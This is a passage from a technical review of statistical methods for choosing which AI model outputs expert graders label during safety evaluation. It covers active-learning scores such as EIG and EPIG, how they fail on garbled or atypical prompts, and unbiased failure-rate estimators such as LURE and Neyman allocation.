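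These are real human labels, which is rare in this literature, but they concern the quality of summaries, not safety. A single batch of 320 would use most of a 400-label budget. Melo and colleagues also tuned the weight of the entropy term on a separate labelled set that a safety evaluator would not have.

Later work has not settled how much prompt selection helps. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a guarantee on the number of comparisons needed and reports consistent gains over earlier methods, but it selects pairs of responses rather than prompts. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also selects response pairs and leaves the choice of prompts to future work. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) selects prompts by predictive entropy, then chooses the response pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. It uses the labels to train models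 of up to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or better at following instructions. Selection gave no consistent advantage over random choice and took 20 times as long per round. Its clearest benefit was preventing occasional collapses in the general abilities of one small model.

That result weakens the case for active selection in training, but it does not refute BAL-PM. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which did not include EIG or a term for diversity across the whole batch, and automatic judges supplied the labels.

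### Large batches or frequent updates

A batch relies on scores that become outdated as labels come in. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues measured how quickly this happens on the digit images. Starting from 20 labels, they ranked the images by EIG and then kept labelling one at a time. After about 50 more labels, the images that had ranked in the top 1% tended to rank low, because the classifier had learned from similar ones. In another test, they kept selecting images using frozen scores. With scores frozen at 20 labels, accuracy kept up with one-at-a-time selection for about 20 more labels and then fell behind. With scores frozen at 120 labels, the next 50 choices did as well as choices made with updated scores.

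This favours small batches at first and larger ones later, as does the finding by Shen and colleagues that smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved D-optimal selection. For the 360 labels in the example, the evaluator might use batches of 20, 20, 40, 40, 60, 60 and 120, with six refits between them. These sizes are a guess, since the tests on digits had ten equally common classes. When failures are rare, a small batch may well contain none, so the early scores may stay unreliable for longer.

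Updating between batches matters less for a method like *ProEval*, whose choice of prompts does not depend on the grades. With a logistic surrogate, small early batches are worth some extra scheduling, especially if experts can grade 20 outputs in a morning and the evaluator can refit the surrogate over lunch.

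## Why the criteria can favour uninformative extremes

The highest-scoring prompt in the pool can still be a waste of an expert's time. This can happen for two reasons, which need different remedies. Sometimes the surrogate is accurate, but the score measures information about something that hardly matters, such as a parameter that affects only a few odd prompts. In other cases, the surrogate is wrong about the prompt, and that error produces the high score.

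### Odd prompts and irrelevant parameters

Suppose one prompt in a thousand is a stray, such as a fragment of computer code or a line in a language that appears nowhere else in the pool. The surrogate needs a separate parameter for each stray, because labels on other prompts provide no information about it. That parameter stays uncertain, so strays can have the highest EIG in the pool. In a pool of 10,000 prompts, they would take up ten of the 400 labels. At the same rate, a pool of a million would contain a thousand strays, enough to take up all 400.

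*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* shows a similar effect in a simulation with two-dimensional inputs and yes-or-no labels. Each of 100 runs started with four labelled inputs and used EIG to choose more until 50 were labelled. The pools ranged from 100 to 100,000 inputs, all drawn from the same distribution. The classifier was less accurate with larger pools, and with 100,000 inputs EIG did far worse than random selection. A larger pool contains more inputs that lie far from the rest, and those tended to have the highest EIG.

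The paper also proves that information about a model can be useless for the predictions that matter. Its example is a smooth unknown function observed at the points $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$. As $M$ grows, the information about the function as a whole increases without limit, while the information about its values between 0 and 1 falls to zero. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal, 2021) had made the same argument with a regression example in which EIG is highest infinitely far from the data. In such a case, adding inputs to the pool can only move the selection further from the data.

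### Expected predictive information gain

Both papers recommend EPIG, the prediction-oriented score mentioned earlier, whose full name is expected predictive information gain. It first needs a target distribution, meaning the prompts for which the evaluator wants good predictions. If $x_*$ is a random prompt from this distribution and $y_*$ is its label, then

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\Big[H[y_* \mid x_*] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[y_* \mid x_*, y, x]\big]\Big]$$

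This is the average drop in uncertainty about the label of a random target prompt once an expert has graded $x$. David MacKay proposed a version in 1992 that averaged the gain over a fixed set of inputs.

The unfamiliar kind of prompt described earlier has a failure probability of 0.1 in half the draws and 0.9 in the other half. Its EIG is 0.53 bits however many similar prompts there are. A label on one such prompt provides 0.32 bits of information about the label on another. With 500 of them in a pool of 10,000, the EPIG of each is 5% of 0.32, or 0.016 bits. A prompt with the same probabilities but no similar prompts in the pool has an EPIG 500 times smaller.

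In tests with two types of classifier and up to 300 labels, EPIG produced classifiers that were about as accurate as those from EIG, or more accurate, on three standard datasets of telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings. Across three versions of a handwritten digit dataset, EPIG's advantage over EIG was largest when the task was to tell ones from sevens but the pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers, so four in five images were irrelevant. EPIG also did better than predictive entropy on all three versions.

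The researchers knew the target distribution in those tests, but EPIG also performed well when they used the pool as a stand-in for it. An evaluator who wants the failure rate of a pool does not need a stand-in, because the pool is the target. However, these experiments measured classifier accuracy. For estimating a failure rate, the reduction in its variance is a more direct score, as the example of animal anaesthetics showed.

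An evaluator could instead try to remove irrelevant prompts beforehand. According to the paper, however, this requires knowing which ones are irrelevant, and an unusual prompt can share important features with common ones. For example, a request for a drug dose in misspelt slang might look irrelevant, but its label could reveal how experts grade hundreds of other dosing prompts.

### When the surrogate is wrong about a prompt

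EPIG takes its probabilities from the surrogate, as EIG does, so neither score can correct the surrogate's mistakes. Saravanan and colleagues show how such mistakes affect EIG. They compare the computed EIG with a true EIG, which uses the probabilities with which people would really give each label. Each is the entropy of the label minus its average entropy with $\theta$ known, so subtracting one from the other gives

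$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \mathrm{EIG}_{\text{true}}(x) + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H_{\text{true}}[y \mid \theta, x] - H[y \mid \theta, x]\big]}_{\text{average overconfidence}} + \underbrace{H[y \mid x] - H_{\text{true}}[y \mid x]}_{\text{mismatch in label entropy}}$$

The middle term is positive when the surrogate's predictions, with its parameters fixed, are more certain than they should be. Maximising the EIG therefore tends to select prompts where the surrogate is overconfident.

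Suppose the pool contains a garbled prompt with an equally garbled reply. Half the posterior draws give it a 0.02 probability of being unsafe and the other half give 0.98. Experts cannot make sense of the reply and split evenly, whatever the surrogate's parameters are. The surrogate's average prediction of 0.5 is therefore correct, but its draws wrongly imply that the parameters almost determine the label. The computed EIG is $1 - 0.14 = 0.86$ bits, while the true EIG is zero.

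| Prompt | Computed EIG | True EIG | Average overconfidence | Mismatch in label entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled | 0.86 bits | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Wrongly judged routine | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.80 |

The second row is the earlier case where every draw gives 0.01 but three experts in ten would call the output unsafe. The surrogate is overconfident here too, but the last term cancels the error. A prompt gets a falsely high score only if its draws are confident but disagree. Saravanan and colleagues argue that such prompts are easy to find far from the existing data, because a sensible model is usually uncertain overall there even when each parameter setting gives a definite prediction.

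Logistic regression on embeddings can easily produce such draws. Ignoring the intercept, tripling an embedding's length without changing its direction triples the log-odds in every draw. An ordinary reply with failure probabilities of 0.21 and 0.79 has an EIG of 0.25 bits. Tripling the length of its embedding moves the probabilities to 0.02 and 0.98 and raises the EIG to 0.86 bits.

Grading the garbled prompt wastes a label and also distorts the prediction for the ordinary reply. If the expert happens to call the garbled prompt unsafe, the draws that gave it a 0.98 probability of being unsafe end up with 98% of the weight, and the predicted failure rate for the ordinary reply jumps from 50% to 77%. A safe label would instead lower that rate to 23%. If a second expert then gives a similar garbled prompt the opposite label, the weights return to half and half, and the next such prompt scores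 0.86 bits again.

### Searching for a face

The main demonstration by Saravanan and colleagues is a simulated police interview. In each of 50 rounds, a witness sees four images and ranks the two that most resemble a suspect. The surrogate predicts these rankings from the embeddings of a face-recognition network. When a standard algorithm adjusted the pixels of all four images to maximise the EIG, the results looked like random noise. No person can rank noise by its likeness to a face, so the simulated witness gave meaningless answers. By the end of the search, the posterior was concentrated on faces that had almost no similarity to the suspect's.

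In a control run, the simulated witness responded to noise exactly as the surrogate predicted, and the search succeeded. The search algorithm therefore worked, and the main experiment failed because the surrogate incorrectly predicted how a witness would respond to noise. No people took part, so the researchers had to assume how a real witness would respond, but random answers are a reasonable guess.

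### Errors spread over ordinary prompts

A surrogate can also be somewhat wrong about every prompt, for example because it assumes a straight line where the truth is a curve. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, divide the resulting prediction error into three parts. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $\bar f$ the best approximation that the surrogate can represent, and $\hat f$ the surrogate after training. Averaged over the target distribution, the squared error is

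$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f^*)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\big]$$

No choice of labels can change the first part. The second measures how far training has left the surrogate from its own best version.

In one of their tests, the true curve is $1 + 2x - 0.5x^2$ for $x$ between −4 and 4, and the surrogate is a straight line. EIG, like D-optimality, puts the labels at the two ends of the range. A line through the ends of this curve misses the middle by 8 units and has a mean squared error of 34.1, leaving noise aside, compared with 5.7 for the best line. The difference of 28.4 is the second part of the error. More labels at the ends would not reduce it, but labelling enough random points across the range would bring the fitted line close to the best one.

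The third part is zero in that example, as it is for any linear regression, but in other models it can be positive or negative. Suppose experts would fail 20% of a group of outputs and the surrogate's best version predicts 15%. If the trained surrogate predicts 12%, the two errors add up to eight percentage points. If it predicts 18%, they partly cancel and leave a total error of two points.

Tang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error. The limit is proportional to the largest ratio between any prompt's share of the target distribution and its share of the labels. In the running example, suppose the 9,500 prompts that are not about doses make up 95% of the pool but receive only 10% of the labels. The ratio is then 9.5. The paper does not show how close the real error comes to this limit.

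Their first remedy, R-I, multiplies the EIG by a term for representativeness:

$$\text{R-I}(x) = \mathrm{EIG}(x)\left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{D(A \cup \{x\})}{D(A)}\right)$$

Here $A$ is the set of prompts graded so far, and $D$ measures how much a set of prompts differs from the target distribution. The second remedy, R-IDeA, multiplies R-I by another term, which is meant to favour prompts where the two errors add up, as with the prediction of 12%. Finding these prompts would require knowing the truth. Instead, the method trains a second model to disagree with the surrogate while still fitting the labels, and favours prompts where the two models differ widely. But predictions of 12% and 18% are equally far from 15%, and the paper's theorem that a wide gap is enough does not account for this difference in sign. The case for the extra term therefore depends on the experiments.

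In the main comparisons, R-IDeA had the lowest error on all three simulated tasks, ahead of R-I, EIG and random selection. The tasks were fitting the line, locating signal sources and timing blood samples. The third part of the error is zero when fitting the line, so at least that improvement over R-I must have another source.

The results depended heavily on the settings. When Tang and colleagues added a cubic term to the curve and set $\lambda$ to 0.25, which gives most of the weight to informativeness, both methods did worse than random selection. R-IDeA also did worse than random selection at timing blood samples with $\lambda = 0.25$ and at locating sources with $\lambda = 1$. The researchers have no automatic way to choose the settings.

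The formula may explain why a low $\lambda$ is risky. Suppose grading an ordinary prompt would halve $D$ and grading the garbled one would leave it unchanged. With $\lambda = 1$, the ordinary prompt scores 0.13 and the garbled one zero. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the garbled prompt scores higher, 0.64 to 0.22. After a few hundred labels, one more hardly changes $D$, so with $\lambda = 0.25$ every prompt's EIG is multiplied by about 0.75 and the ranking is nearly the same as for EIG alone. The tasks in the paper were much smaller, with only 10 to 30 measurements.

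### When adaptive selection is robust

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) compared selection by EIG with random selection in simulations of 100 labels each. When the surrogate could represent the truth, even if it was more flexible than necessary, EIG reached accurate predictions sooner and random selection caught up later. When the surrogate was a straight line and the truth was a curve, EIG ended up with worse predictions than random selection, and the gap grew with the surrogate's error.

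The researchers then raised the surrogate's label-noise standard deviation to ten times the true value, and EIG's disadvantage disappeared. This happened even when they kept the inputs EIG had chosen under the original noise level, so the improvement did not come from better choices. Some of it may come from scoring predictions by log-likelihood, which barely penalises a very wide prediction for having the wrong centre, although an evaluator estimating a failure rate needs the centre to be right.

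Assuming more noise also works poorly when failures are rare. If the surrogate models a fifth of all labels as coin flips, it gives every output at least a 10% chance of an unsafe label, which cannot fit a pool where only 2% of outputs are unsafe. The evaluator would need a surrogate that allows more noise for some prompts than for others, and would have to learn from labels which prompts are noisier.

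### Changing the measure of information

Another approach is to keep the surrogate and make the score more cautious. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, imagine an opponent who may alter the surrogate's probabilities within a fixed budget in order to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The budget limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The worst-case information gain turns out to have a closed form, which for safety labels is

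$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}\log_2 \sum_{y}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p(y \mid \theta, x)^{\alpha}\big]\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

$\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Values near 1 give the ordinary EIG, and values near 0 allow for a surrogate that is almost arbitrarily wrong. The evaluator also updates beliefs more slowly by raising the probability of each label to the power $\alpha$ before applying Bayes' rule. With yes-or-no labels, this score takes about as much computation as EIG.

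The paper tested the method on 10,000 simulated experiments in each of two settings. In a comparison of two product variants with more variable results than the model assumed, setting $\alpha$ to 0.115 reduced the typical error from 0.106 to 0.071. In a regression with more outliers than the model assumed, the best value of $\alpha$ reduced it only from 0.257 to 0.247. The evaluator has to choose $\alpha$ in advance by judging how far to trust the surrogate. In a further test with 100 subjects, $\alpha$ values of 0.147 and below assigned every subject to the same variant. Average error was lowest at 0.147, even though an experiment with that value would provide no information about the other variant.

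EIG is the average KL divergence between the posterior and the prior, so a related idea is to replace the KL divergence with another distance. Integral probability metrics are one family of alternatives. Each takes a chosen set of functions and measures the largest difference between any function's average under the posterior and its average under the prior. One member, total variation, is the largest change in the probability of any statement about the parameters. It never exceeds 1, so a tiny probability cannot dominate it, but the posterior still comes from the same surrogate.

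The garbled prompt shows the limits of these changes. The table compares it with the ordinary reply whose embedding is a third as long. The comparison assumes that the surrogate's prediction for the ordinary reply is correct.

| Score | Garbled prompt | Ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|
| EIG | 0.86 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Information about another ordinary reply, as in EPIG | 0.23 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Robust EIG with $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.64 bits | 0.14 bits |
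| EIG if a fifth of labels are coin flips | 0.48 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Average change in belief, total variation | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| True EIG | 0 | 0.25 bits |

Every score except the true one ranks the garbled prompt first. Robust EIG increases that prompt's relative lead because it subtracts more from prompts whose labels the surrogate predicts to be noisy. These scores can make an evaluator more cautious in general, but they cannot identify the prompts on which the surrogate is wrong, because that requires information from outside the surrogate.

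### How far a fixed pool protects the evaluator

A fixed pool already contains some of that information. The algorithm in the face search could set every pixel, while an evaluator can only choose among existing prompts. Saravanan and colleagues also tested selecting from lists of ready-made candidates. With real photographs of faces, results improved as the list grew from 100 to 10,000. With photographs of shoes, picking the best of 1,000 worked slightly better than their own method.

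Choosing from a list of candidates gave less protection in the paper's test on locating signal sources. The surrogate was accurate only inside eight small circles. With the published settings, only about three candidates in 10,000 should fall outside them, so a list of 1,000 would contain one about every third round. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates still did worse than picking the best of five. The paper also attributes this to noise in the EIG estimates, a problem that a longer list makes worse.

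A pool of well-written prompts probably resembles the photographs more closely. But safety pools often include scraped or machine-generated text, and some contain deliberate distortions such as encoded requests. The experts also grade replies, and a model may answer a clear prompt with nonsense.

Clean prompts do not protect against errors that affect the whole pool. Sloman and colleagues tested this with a fixed set of 200 simple gambles, each a choice between a bet and no change. The simulated participants chose according to a realistic psychological theory, while the surrogate assumed a classical one that could not reproduce their choices. Although every gamble was easy to understand, selection by EIG led to worse predictions over the 200 gambles than random selection. A safety surrogate that misses something experts care about could fail in the same way on a carefully edited pool.

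### Penalties and random prompts

DiffBED, the method from the face search, adds a penalty for unrealistic experiments. It samples an experiment $x$ with probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\big(\alpha\,\mathrm{EIG}(x)\big)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of realistic experiments, learned from unlabelled examples, and this $\alpha$ sets the weight on information. In the face search, DiffBED produced recognisable faces and came closest to the suspect. For a pool of prompts, a language model could supply $p_{\text{ref}}$. The drawback for safety work is that attackers often write unusual prompts on purpose, and a penalty would steer the evaluator away from them.

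If the evaluator treats every prompt in the pool as equally realistic, this rule becomes a form of the randomised selection described for batches. The randomisation alone offers some protection. Suppose ten garbled prompts score 0.86 bits each and the other 9,990 score 0.05. Picking the highest score always selects a garbled prompt, while picking with probability proportional to score selects one only 1.7% of the time. The drawback is that nearly all the other picks are close to uniformly random.

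A simpler precaution is to read the highest-scoring prompts and replies before sending them to experts. People without medical training can recognise a garbled reply, and reading 20 takes minutes. This avoids the difficulty with filtering for relevance, because it is much easier to judge whether a text makes sense than whether its label would be informative. Reading them does not help with errors in ordinary prompts.

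For those, Sloman and colleagues suggest adding exploratory trials, and random prompts are the simplest kind. If a quarter of the 400 labels go to uniformly random prompts, every kind of prompt gets, on average, at least a quarter of the labels it would get if all 400 were chosen at random. The ratio in the limit from Tang and colleagues is then at most 4, however extreme the other 300 choices are. The random labels also show whether the surrogate's predictions are roughly right on average, although at a 2% failure rate the hundred would include only about two unsafe outputs. This leaves a hundred fewer labels for studying where failures come from.

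## Turning chosen labels into an honest failure rate

The 100 labels on random prompts give an unbiased but imprecise estimate of the failure rate. The other 300 could make it more precise if the evaluator corrects for the uneven selection.

Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs as suspicious. Experts would call 20% of these unsafe, and 0.2% of the other 9,000. The pool contains 200 + 18 = 218 unsafe outputs, so the failure rate is 2.18%. An evaluator who uses all 400 labels on suspicious outputs and averages them will report about 20%. Giving 200 labels to each group lowers the average to 10.1%, still more than four times the true rate. Statisticians call this error selection bias, and collecting more labels in the same proportions does not reduce it.

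*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) warns that testing a model where it is least certain will probably overstate its errors. The effect is stronger for overconfident models, so it can also distort comparisons between models. The same bias does less harm in training, and *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) found that it can even help neural networks trained on little data. It has no such benefit when estimating a failure rate.

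### Weighting by the chance of selection

The standard correction comes from survey statistics. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson proposed in 1952 to divide each observation by its inclusion probability, the chance that the sample would contain it. For safety labels, the estimate is

$$\hat p_{\text{HT}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in A}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $A$ is the set of graded outputs and $\pi_i$ is the inclusion probability of output $i$. The output enters the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and then contributes $y_i/\pi_i$, so its average contribution is $y_i$. The whole sum therefore averages to the number of unsafe outputs in the pool.

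With 200 random labels in each group, the inclusion probability is 1/5 for a suspicious output and 1/45 for any other output. Each unsafe output that experts find therefore counts as five in the suspicious group and 45 in the other. On average, they find 40 unsafe outputs in the suspicious group and 0.4 in the other, so the estimated total averages $40 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 45 = 218$ unsafe outputs.

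This works when the evaluator fixes the inclusion probabilities before grading starts. If the evaluator refits the surrogate between rounds, a prompt's overall chance of inclusion depends on every label the graders might have given, so it is impractical to calculate. But the evaluator knows the chance of picking each prompt in the current round, and a different estimator can use that instead.

### LURE

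The levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), from Farquhar and colleagues, starts from an estimate for each round. In round $m$, the evaluator picks output $i$ from those still ungraded with probability $q_m(i)$. If $i_m$ is the output picked, the estimate for that round is

$$a_m = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{y_{i_m}}{q_m(i_m)} + \sum_{t<m} y_{i_t}\right)$$

The sum on the right is the number of unsafe outputs already found. The first term, averaged over the possible picks, equals the number of unsafe outputs still ungraded, because the probability of each pick cancels the $q_m$ in the denominator. The estimate therefore averages to the true failure rate, however much the earlier labels influenced $q_m$.

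A plain average of these estimates is also unbiased, but it counts early labels too heavily. Even under uniform selection, the first of 400 labels would have a weight of 1.04 and the last a weight of 0.96. LURE instead weights the rounds so that the average label weight is exactly 1 at every position, hence "levelled". With $n$ labels in total, the result is

$$\hat p_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} v_m\, y_{i_m}, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{N-n}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m(i_m)} - 1\right)$$

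In round $m$, $N-m+1$ outputs are still ungraded, so uniform selection would give each a probability of $1/(N-m+1)$. The product $(N-m+1)\,q_m(i_m)$ is the ratio of the chosen output's probability to this uniform probability. If the ratio is 1, the bracket is zero and the label has a weight of 1. A ratio above 1 makes the bracket negative and the weight less than 1, while a ratio below 1 makes the weight greater than 1.

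The fraction in front of the bracket scales the correction to the share of the pool that remains ungraded. In the running example it only rises from 0.96 in the first round to 1 in the last, but it matters when the sample covers much of the pool. If the experts grade everything, all weights become 1 and the estimate is exact.

Suppose the evaluator is ten times as likely to pick any given suspicious output as any other output. In the first round, a suspicious output is then 5.3 times as likely to be picked as under uniform selection, and its label gets a weight of 0.22. Any other output is about half as likely to be picked as under uniform selection, and its label gets a weight of 1.86.

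The same formula works for a random starting batch, where every label has a weight of 1, and for batches of 20, where $q_m$ does not use labels that have not come back yet. The evaluator has to record each probability when picking the prompt, because a later surrogate would give a different one.

The round estimates also provide a standard error. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, prove that LURE's errors approach a bell curve in large samples under certain conditions, and estimate their spread from the scatter of the $a_m$:

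$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{n} c_m^2\,(a_m - \hat p_{\text{LURE}})^2}, \qquad c_m = \frac{N(N-n)}{(N-m)(N-m+1)}$$

An earlier method, from *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025), repeatedly resamples the weighted labels and measures how much their average varies. It is simple to program but has no theoretical guarantee, because it treats the labels as independent even though each pick may depend on earlier ones.

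### Prompts that can never be picked

None of these weights can correct for a prompt that had no chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues show that LURE then underestimates the failure rate, on average, by the number of unsafe outputs among the excluded prompts divided by the size of the pool. If the evaluator never grades anything outside the suspicious group, the estimate averages 2.0% instead of 2.18%. The error is this small only because the judge in this example misses few unsafe outputs. If the other 9,000 outputs failed 2% of the time, the estimate would still average 2.0%, but the true rate would be 3.8%.

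Always grading the prompt with the highest EIG gives that prompt a selection probability of 1 and every other prompt a probability of 0 in each round. Suppose an evaluator grades 400 suspicious prompts this way and finds 80 unsafe outputs spread evenly over the rounds. The plain average is 20%. Putting $q_m = 1$ into the LURE formula gives about 0.4%, which is impossible because the 80 unsafe outputs already found make up 0.8% of the pool. Any other rule that always picks the top-scoring prompt has the same problem.

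Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to turn such a rule into a random one. The evaluator can convert the scores into probabilities, as in the randomised batches described earlier, or follow the rule most of the time and otherwise pick a prompt uniformly at random. Making the probability proportional to EIG is not enough on its own, because the evaluator would never pick the disputed and routine prompts in the earlier table, which have an EIG of zero.

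An evaluator who has graded the 200 prompts with the highest EIG can still get an unbiased estimate of the failure rate by drawing the next 200 at random from the remaining 9,800. Each of the first 200 labels then counts once, and each random label stands for 49 outputs. But the EIG labels add little precision. If all of them came from the suspicious group, the standard error would be 0.93 percentage points, compared with 1.03 for 200 random labels alone.

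### The best selection probabilities

Any positive probabilities make LURE unbiased, but they differ greatly in variance. The variance from one round is proportional to

$$\sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{q_i} - \Big(\sum_i y_i\Big)^2$$

where both sums run over the ungraded outputs. The second part does not depend on the selection probabilities. The evaluator doesn't know the labels in the first part, but the surrogate can supply the expected value of each $y_i^2$. The task is then to minimise $\sum_i \mathbb{E}[y_i^2]/q_i$ with the $q_i$ adding up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one output to another must make no difference, so $\mathbb{E}[y_i^2]/q_i^2$ is the same for all outputs, and

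$$q_i \propto \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[y_i^2]}$$

Active testing papers call the averaged quantity the loss, so this is the root of the expected squared loss. *Importance sampling based active learning for parametric seismic fragility curve estimation* (2021) derives the same rule for a yes-or-no outcome in earthquake engineering. A safety label is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and the best probability of sampling prompt $i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$, where $p_i$ is the surrogate's predicted failure probability.

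Kossen and colleagues recommended sampling in proportion to the expected loss, which for safety labels is $p_i$. They started from a correct rule: if the true labels were known, it would be best to sample in proportion to the loss, and one label would give the exact answer. But Ashouritaklimi and colleagues point out that the variance depends on the squared loss, so the evaluator has to take the expectation before solving for the best probabilities, not afterwards.

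The difference is large when failures are rare. The sum $\sum_i p_i/q_i$ equals the number of outputs times the expected number of failures, both when $q_i \propto p_i$ and when selection is uniform. In the running example, sampling in proportion to $p_i$ would put 92% of the picks in the suspicious group and therefore gain nothing over random sampling, apart from a small effect of the limited pool. Sampling in proportion to $\sqrt{p_i}$ makes suspicious outputs ten times as likely to be picked as the others, rather than a hundred times, and reduces the standard error from 0.73 to 0.41 points.

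These calculations assume that the surrogate is right. If it makes an output a hundred times less likely than uniform selection would, and the evaluator happens to pick that output and an expert calls it unsafe, the label has a weight of about 100. Divided by 400 labels, it raises the estimated failure rate by 25 percentage points. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues mix the probabilities with uniform selection:

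$$q_i' = (1-\varepsilon)\,q_i + \frac{\varepsilon}{N-m+1}$$

No weight can then exceed $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one label can add at most 2.5 points, and the standard error in the example hardly changes.

### Why a known coin flip is worth grading

Suppose the pool contains 500 disputed outputs, and the surrogate correctly gives each a 50% chance of an unsafe label from experts. Grading them has an EIG of zero because their labels would add no information about the parameters. But experts would label about 250 of them unsafe, which adds 2.5 points to the failure rate. LURE and the Horvitz–Thompson estimator don't use the surrogate's predictions after selection, so those 2.5 points can enter the estimate only through graded outputs. If the evaluator grades few of the disputed outputs, the estimate depends heavily on the labels those few happen to get.

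The table compares four outputs whose failure probabilities the evaluator already knows. The last two columns give the relative number of labels each kind of prompt should receive.

| Known failure probability | EIG | Weighting without groups, $\sqrt{p}$ | Weighting within groups, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

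A selection rule that works well for learning can therefore work poorly for estimation. In a test by Kossen and colleagues, selecting by mutual information (another name for EIG) gave worse estimates than selecting by predictive entropy, although entropy is usually the weaker rule for learning.

The last column is for an evaluator who sorts outputs into groups before drawing the sample. If every output in a group is unsafe, one label is enough to give the group's failure rate, and further labels add nothing. LURE has no groups, so it needs many picks from the outputs that are certain to be unsafe to estimate their share of the pool accurately.

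### Neyman allocation

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the pool into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The estimate multiplies each group's observed failure rate by its share of the pool, which is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate in another form. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give its variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \sum_h \left(\frac{N_h}{N}\right)^2 \frac{S_h^2}{n_h}\left(1 - \frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)$$

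Here group $h$ has $N_h$ outputs, $n_h$ labels and a standard deviation of $S_h$, which for safety labels is about $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. The last factor corrects for the group's finite size.

One more label in group $h$ reduces the variance by an amount proportional to $(N_h S_h)^2/(n_h(n_h+1))$. Always giving the next label to the group with the largest reduction produces the best allocation for any budget. Apart from rounding, it satisfies

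$$n_h \propto N_h S_h$$

This is Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. If some groups take longer to grade, the evaluator also divides each group's allocation by the square root of its grading time per label.

In the running example, the suspicious group has 1,000 outputs with a standard deviation of 0.40, and the other group has 9,000 with a standard deviation of 0.045. Multiplying size by standard deviation gives about 400 for each group, so each gets 200 labels. The table leaves out the correction for limited group size, which would lower the figures for uniform, proportional and Neyman sampling to 0.72, 0.65 and 0.38.

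| Method | Suspicious labels | Other labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | about 40 | about 360 | 0.73 points |
| Strata, labels in proportion to size | 40 | 360 | 0.67 |
| LURE, probabilities proportional to $\sqrt{p}$ | about 210 | about 190 | 0.41 |
| Strata, Neyman allocation | 200 | 200 | 0.40 |

Proportional stratification helps little because it only fixes the number of suspicious outputs in the sample. The 40 labels on those outputs still account for 90% of the variance. Neyman allocation assigns five times as many labels to them, which makes the estimate as precise as one from about 1,300 random labels. LURE comes very close to this precision without strata.

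A standard error of 0.40 points describes the average over many samples, and a single sample can look more precise than it is. There is a 67% chance that none of the 200 outputs labeled outside the suspicious group is unsafe. The evaluator would then calculate a standard error of about 0.28 points, because the data would show no variation in a group that accounts for half of the variance.

### When the standard deviations are unknown

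Neyman's formula requires the standard deviations, which depend on the failure rates that the evaluator is trying to learn. Estimating them from a small pilot sample of each group can make the reported failure rate too low. Suppose the judge misses more failures than the evaluator thinks, so that the 9,000 unsuspicious outputs fail 2% of the time. A pilot of 20 labels from that group would have a 67% chance of finding no failures. The group's estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would assign all 360 remaining labels to the suspicious group. The evaluator would report a failure rate of about 2.0% when the true rate was 3.8%.

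*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that noise from a small pilot can make estimated Neyman allocation less efficient than balanced allocation. Using judge scores instead of a pilot carries a similar risk. In an example from *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), nearly perfect scores cut one group's quota from 25 labels to 5, even though the group still contributed substantial uncertainty.

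To avoid committing too early, Morikawa and colleagues draw a plausible standard deviation for each group from a posterior before every pick, then give the next label to the group with the largest reduction under those draws. A group with few labels has a wide posterior, so its draw is sometimes high and it gets another label.

Liu and colleagues use a simpler safeguard, adding a constant to every group's estimated standard deviation. Their constant, 0.75, is larger than the highest standard deviation a yes-or-no label can have, so it moves the allocation most of the way back to proportional. In the running example, the suspicious group would get 55 labels, and the standard error would be 0.58 points. With a constant of 0.05, that group would get 138 labels, leaving 262 for outputs that seem safe, and the standard error would be 0.42 points. For rare failures, the smaller constant looks like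 the better compromise.

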